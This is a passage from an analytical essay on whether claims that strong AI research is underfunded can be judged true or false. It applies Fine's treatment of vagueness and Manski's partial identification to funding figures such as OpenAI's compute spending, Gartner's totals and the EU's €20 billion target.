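The forecast would probably fail. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which would have met the condition by itself. But very likely no AI of 2025 could have passed the test of 100 jobs. GPT-5, for example, couldn't form new long-term memories, and an employee with that limitation would struggle to get through a month in most offices.

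Goertzel could fairly object that most of this money came too late to produce anything by 2025. If he thought research needed seven years to produce results, he could have required the $5 billion by the end of 2018. He could also have limited the rule to projects that combine several methods, which might have excluded OpenAI's spending. Either change might leave the forecast untested today, but readers in 2013 would have known which spending would count as a test.

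Goertzel could still make the 2020 claim testable, since its seven years end in 2027. He would need to say how much money TrueAGI has received since 2020 and how much would have been reasonable.

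## Can anything be concluded without an agreed definition or an exact figure?

Few people who call strong AI research underfunded say which spending they count or how much would be enough. Even those who do can't get complete figures. Can a claim with these gaps be true or false at all?

### The case for "no"

The claim S(R) < T compares two amounts, but without a counting rule R, S(R) has no value. The claim is then neither true nor false, like "x is less than 10" when x hasn't been specified.

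How much the world spent on strong AI in 2013 depends on what counts as strong AI, so more research wouldn't settle the question. An accountant with every invoice in the world would still have to decide whether to count brain simulation. By contrast, few people know how many staff DeepMind had on 1 June 2013, but that question has a correct answer, which anyone with the payroll could find.

Without a rule, people can also seem to disagree when they are only counting different things, as with the totals of $5 million and $2,005 million for Larkspur and its neighbours.

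*Vague So Untrue* takes the stricter view that vague sentences are untrue. If so, "strong AI research is underfunded" is untrue when said without a counting rule, however small the budgets are.

It seems possible to draw some conclusions without an agreed rule for what counts as spending on strong AI. For example, under any rule that someone would seriously propose, the world spent less than its entire income on strong AI in 2025. The same reasoning may work for less trivial claims.

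### Truth under every reasonable meaning

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) allows for such cases by treating a vague word as one whose meaning is incomplete. For example, he invents a meaning of "nice" for whole numbers in which any number above 15 is nice and any number below 13 is not. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false.

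Someone could complete the definition by making every number above 13 nice, for example, or every number above 14. Fine counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. So "20 is nice" is true, and so is "there are more than a hundred nice numbers", even though nobody has said exactly where the nice numbers begin.

A counting rule is a way of making "investment in strong AI" precise. The comparison with "nice" isn't perfect, because Fine distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. Whether to count Blue Brain is a borderline case, like 14, but counting by stated aim and counting by organisation are more like two meanings of one phrase. The difference hardly matters here, because if a claim is true on every meaning the speaker could reasonably have had in mind, listeners don't need to know which one it was.

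### Conclusions from incomplete data

Even under a precise rule, some of the figures would be missing. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes partial identification, a way to draw conclusions from the figures that remain. Economists who use it report the range of answers that fit the data and a few believable assumptions, rather than one best guess.

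Suppose a researcher asks 100 AI labs whether they spend more than $10 million a year on research. Eighty labs answer, and 60 of them say yes, which is 75% of those that answered. Let s be the unknown share of the silent labs that spend more than $10 million. The share of all labs is then

0.75 × 0.8 + s × 0.2

Since s must be between 0 and 1, between 60% and 80% of labs spend more than $10 million. The researcher can conclude that most labs do, but not that 70% do. Asking 10,000 labs wouldn't narrow the range if a fifth of them still refused to answer.

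Many researchers would report 75%, assuming that the silent labs are like the rest. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. It would be doubtful here, since some labs may stay silent because they are large and secretive. He says stronger assumptions can give sharper conclusions but make them less credible.

Weak assumptions may produce a range too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of unanswered survey questions in 1954, but later played it down for this reason.

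### The test

We can combine the two ideas by working out the least and the most that spending could be under each counting rule a reasonable person might use. We then compare the lowest of these figures, L, and the highest, U, with the standard, T.

| Where the standard lies | Verdict |
|---|---|
| U is below T | Spending is too small under every allowed rule |
| L is at or above T | Spending is enough under every allowed rule |
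| T is above L but no higher than U | The bounds don't settle it |

In the Larkspur example, L was $5 million and U was $2,005 million. A critic who thinks the field needs $3 billion is right under all the rules in that table, and one who thinks it needs $4 million is wrong under all of them. Whether a critic who thinks it needs $500 million is right depends on the rule.

When the bounds don't settle the matter, agreeing on a definition may not settle it either. Suppose T is $2 billion. If one rule gives exactly $1 billion and another exactly $3 billion, people have to choose a rule. But if the evidence is so poor that each rule gives anything from $1 billion to $3 billion, choosing one won't help, and people need better figures.

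### The $25 trillion optimum

Epoch AI's GATE model gave $25 trillion as the recommended investment in AI for 2025. An upper bound on actual investment, such as total spending on AI of any kind, is enough to test whether the world fell short.

The market research company Gartner (2026) puts that at $1.76 trillion for 2025. Its total includes $976 billion for infrastructure, $436 billion for services and $283 billion for software, much of which has nothing to do with strong AI. AI models account for only $15 billion. The $25 trillion is 14 times Gartner's total. Potlogea and Ho's more cautious version of the model gives about $16 trillion, which is still nine times the total.

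Gartner's total is used here as an upper bound, so it matters only if the total is too low. It probably counts some money twice, since it includes both the servers that cloud companies buy and the computing that they rent out, but this can only make the total too high. It may also miss some spending, such as the pay of a lab's own researchers. Gartner (2025) had forecast nearly $1.5 trillion for the same year, over $250 billion less than the later count. To reverse the verdict, however, the later count would have to have missed more than $23 trillion, which is over a fifth of world output.

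So investment in 2025 was below GATE's recommendation on any reasonable definition. But a reader who thinks GATE's figure is 20 times too high can accept this and still deny that the world underinvested.

### Ten years of work by 200 researchers

A lower bound on funding can show that a modest standard has been met. In his 2013 forecast of human-level AI by 2025, Goertzel did not say how much money would be "enough," so any test has to assume an amount. Suppose he would have been content with 200 researchers working for ten years. At $500,000 a year each, they would cost $1 billion in total.

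One project that clearly counts as strong AI research and spent $1 billion is enough to show that funding reached that level. OpenAI says that it is building AGI, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 alone. Adding other labs or earlier years could only raise the total, so funding was at least about five times the threshold, whether or not brain simulation counts. If the standard is 200 researchers instead of $1 billion, it was probably met too, since a lab could hardly use $5 billion of research computing with fewer.

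This argument works only if OpenAI clearly counts as strong AI research. A definition that excludes language models would remove the whole $5 billion, and the lower bound would fall to whatever the remaining projects spent, which could be less than $1 billion. Funding was therefore sufficient if every lab that says it is building AGI counts, but the question remains open if the definition includes only certain methods.

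A larger standard would also change the result. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a survey at a 2009 conference that asked AGI researchers to imagine $100 billion in funding, though because of a typo, some of them read $1 billion. Known spending on R&D compute by two labs, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic from January 2025 to September 2026, totals roughly $18 billion. That exceeds $1 billion but is not enough to show that the field has received $100 billion.

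### The EU's €20 billion a year

The European Court of Auditors interprets the EU's target as investing €20 billion in each year of this decade. That standard falls between the bounds, so the estimates for 2023 by Fonteneau and colleagues allow several answers about whether the EU met it that year.

| What counts | € billion, 2023 | €20 billion target |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items in the OECD's method | 220 to 294 | Met |
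| R&D, using AI's share of publications | 56 | Met |
| R&D, using the average of both shares | 33.4 | Met |
| R&D, using AI's share of patents | 11 | Missed |

The lower bound (L) is €11 billion and the upper bound (U) is €294 billion, so the bounds alone don't settle whether strong AI research is underfunded. A reader who counts all ten items and trusts the OECD's coefficients has a clear answer, but one who counts only R&D must also choose between publications and patents.

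The wording of the target does rule out some ways of counting. The target covers public and private investment together, so public spending alone can't be measured against it. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute 16% of the EU's AI R&D, or about €5.3 billion, to the public sector, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that governments missed the target by nearly €15 billion.

The EU has since announced much larger amounts. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) lists a €200 billion target from February 2025 and a further €100 billion in a later package, and asks whether anyone can verify the investment claims behind the policy. By the OECD's method, the EU invested more than €200 billion in 2023 alone. Either the new target covers far less than the OECD's figure, or the EU had met it more than a year before announcing it.

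### How hidden research changes the bounds

Discovering a secret project can only raise the total, so it can't overturn a conclusion that funding is sufficient. If OpenAI alone spent more than the standard, a hidden laboratory in another country wouldn't change that conclusion.

A verdict of "too little" is more exposed. If U covers only visible spending and H is the most that could be hidden, the verdict holds only if

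U + H < T

This is no obstacle when T is $25 trillion. For smaller standards, the critic needs a limit on H, and chip sales can provide one for computing. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. That figure includes chips that went to secret projects, unless a government can secretly make large numbers of its own. Renting all 16 million for a year would cost $280 billion at $2 an hour each, or $420 billion at $3.

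A critic who thinks strong AI needs $500 billion of computing a year could therefore have shown a shortage at the end of 2025 without knowing anything about secret labs, or which chips did research and which served customers. The argument fails for a critic who sets the standard at $50 billion, because renting all the chips would cost far more than that.

### Does a trend need less than a level?

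People who disagree about how much the world spends on strong AI may still agree that the amount has grown. This is partly because a constant error cancels out in comparisons between years, as it does in comparisons between fields.

The two years should be compared under one rule at a time. Suppose spending was between $5 million and $2,005 million last year, depending on the rule, and between $10 million and $4,010 million this year. If spending doubled under every rule, it grew whichever rule is right, even though it may appear to have fallen because the ranges overlap.

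Fine makes a similar point about a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the border puts the blob on both sides. In the same way, a comparison between last year and this year can't use a wide rule for one and a narrow rule for the other.

Growth since 2013 passes this test under most rules. Our World in Data, which counted corporate investment in AI broadly, found a roughly 30-fold rise between 2013 and 2021. Growth is also large if projects are counted by their stated aim. DeepMind was spending perhaps $17 million a year in 2013, and even if all other AGI projects had spent $200 million between them, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 would be 23 times the 2013 total. The exception is again a rule that excludes language models. GCRI's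 survey, which left out most deep learning, found that the field gained only two projects between 2017 and 2020, so spending under such a rule may have hardly changed.

The older and newer methods of estimating the EU's AI investment differ about tenfold for 2019, but both show that it was growing. The Joint Research Centre reported a 39% rise in 2019, and Evas and colleagues reported a rise of 20% to 28% in 2020.

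The agreement doesn't extend to the size of the growth. Fonteneau and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2023 investment rose by 154% in telecoms equipment and by 142% in software and databases, but R&D investment rose by less than inflation. A critic who counts only R&D could therefore say that real spending fell.

Forecasting from a trend requires still more information. The Joint Research Centre calculated that if growth stayed at a similar level after 2019, the EU would be investing €22.4 billion by 2025, which is roughly the result of adding the same number of euros every year. If investment had kept growing by 39% a year, it would have reached €57 billion to €65 billion by then. The EU would have passed €20 billion in about 2024 with constant yearly increases in euros, and in 2022 with 39% annual growth.

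Growth also can't show that a field has enough money, since a budget can rise 30-fold and remain far below T. But if spending has grown under every allowed rule and T hasn't risen, we can conclude, without knowing T, that any shortage has shrunk. However, T may well have changed since 2013. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of strong AI, while finding that a problem is harder than expected raises it.

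### Who decides which rules are allowed?

One could object that choosing the allowed rules is just another way of defining investment in strong AI. Fine's account has the same gap, because he doesn't define what makes a way of sharpening a word admissible. He recognises that this can be vague too, so there can be borderline cases of being a borderline case.

The objection is right that the list requires judgement, but agreeing on a list is much easier than agreeing on one rule. Someone who counts by stated aim and someone who counts by organisation can each accept that the other's rule is reasonable. They can also ignore every rule whose total falls between the lowest and the highest, because only those two totals affect the verdict. If they aren't sure whether to allow a rule, they can include it and check whether the verdict changes. In the case of the $25 trillion, a doubtful rule would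 change the verdict only if it gave a spending total more than 14 times Gartner's.

A critic can still rig the list by allowing only rules that count his own project, and he will then always find a shortage. Manski calls picking assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy", and includes it among the causes of false certainty in policy research. The opposite mistake is to allow every rule, including one that counts all spending on primary schools because AI researchers learned to read there. U would then be so high that almost no claim of underfunding could succeed.

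### A large total can hide a neglected approach

Goertzel could accept all three verdicts and still complain that nobody funds predictive coding, because bounds on total spending don't show how labs divide the money. Experts have long thought that the division matters. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) found that the experts surveyed at the 2009 conference were sceptical about the effect of massive funding, especially if it went to relatively few approaches. According to AI Impacts, imagining the extra billions moved their forecasts by only a few years. Much of the money since then has gone to language models, so it is closer to the concentrated funding they doubted than to what they might have wanted.

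Total spending on AI can show that one approach is underfunded, but not that it has enough money. If the world spent less on all AI than predictive coding needed, predictive coding would certainly be short of money. But even if the total is a hundred times what predictive coding needs, predictive coding may receive almost none of it.

The complaint about predictive coding needs its own test, with bounds on spending for that approach. Researchers can probably agree on what counts as predictive coding more easily than on what counts as strong AI. But the data would be harder to get, because an outsider would have to know what a few small teams spend and whether any large lab has an undisclosed project.

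### When people dispute the standard too

A standard can be as uncertain as the spending, so it should have bounds too. We can then conclude that spending is too small only if its upper bound, U, is below the lowest reasonable standard, and that it is enough only if its lower bound, L, is at or above the highest.

GATE's verdict is the same at $16 trillion and $25 trillion because U is far below both. But both figures come from one model. People who want to slow AI down until it is safer may set the best level for society below what labs already spend. If we accept their standard as well as GATE's, T could be anywhere from less than L to far more than U, and no verdict is possible. Agreeing on a definition of strong AI wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about whether more of it would be good.

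A funder may have to act anyway. For choices such as which medical treatment to use, Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret. The decision-maker finds the largest loss each option could cause, compared with the best option in hindsight, and chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest.

Suppose a foundation is considering a $10 million grant for research on predictive coding. If the approach is underfunded, the grant will produce $30 million of benefits, and refusing would forgo a net gain of $20 million. If the approach already has enough money, the grant will produce only $4 million, and making it would waste $6 million. Refusing risks the larger loss, so the foundation should make the grant even without knowing whether predictive coding is underfunded. If the grant could produce at most $12 million, refusing would forgo at most $2 million, which is less than the $6 million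 that giving could waste, so the foundation should keep its money.
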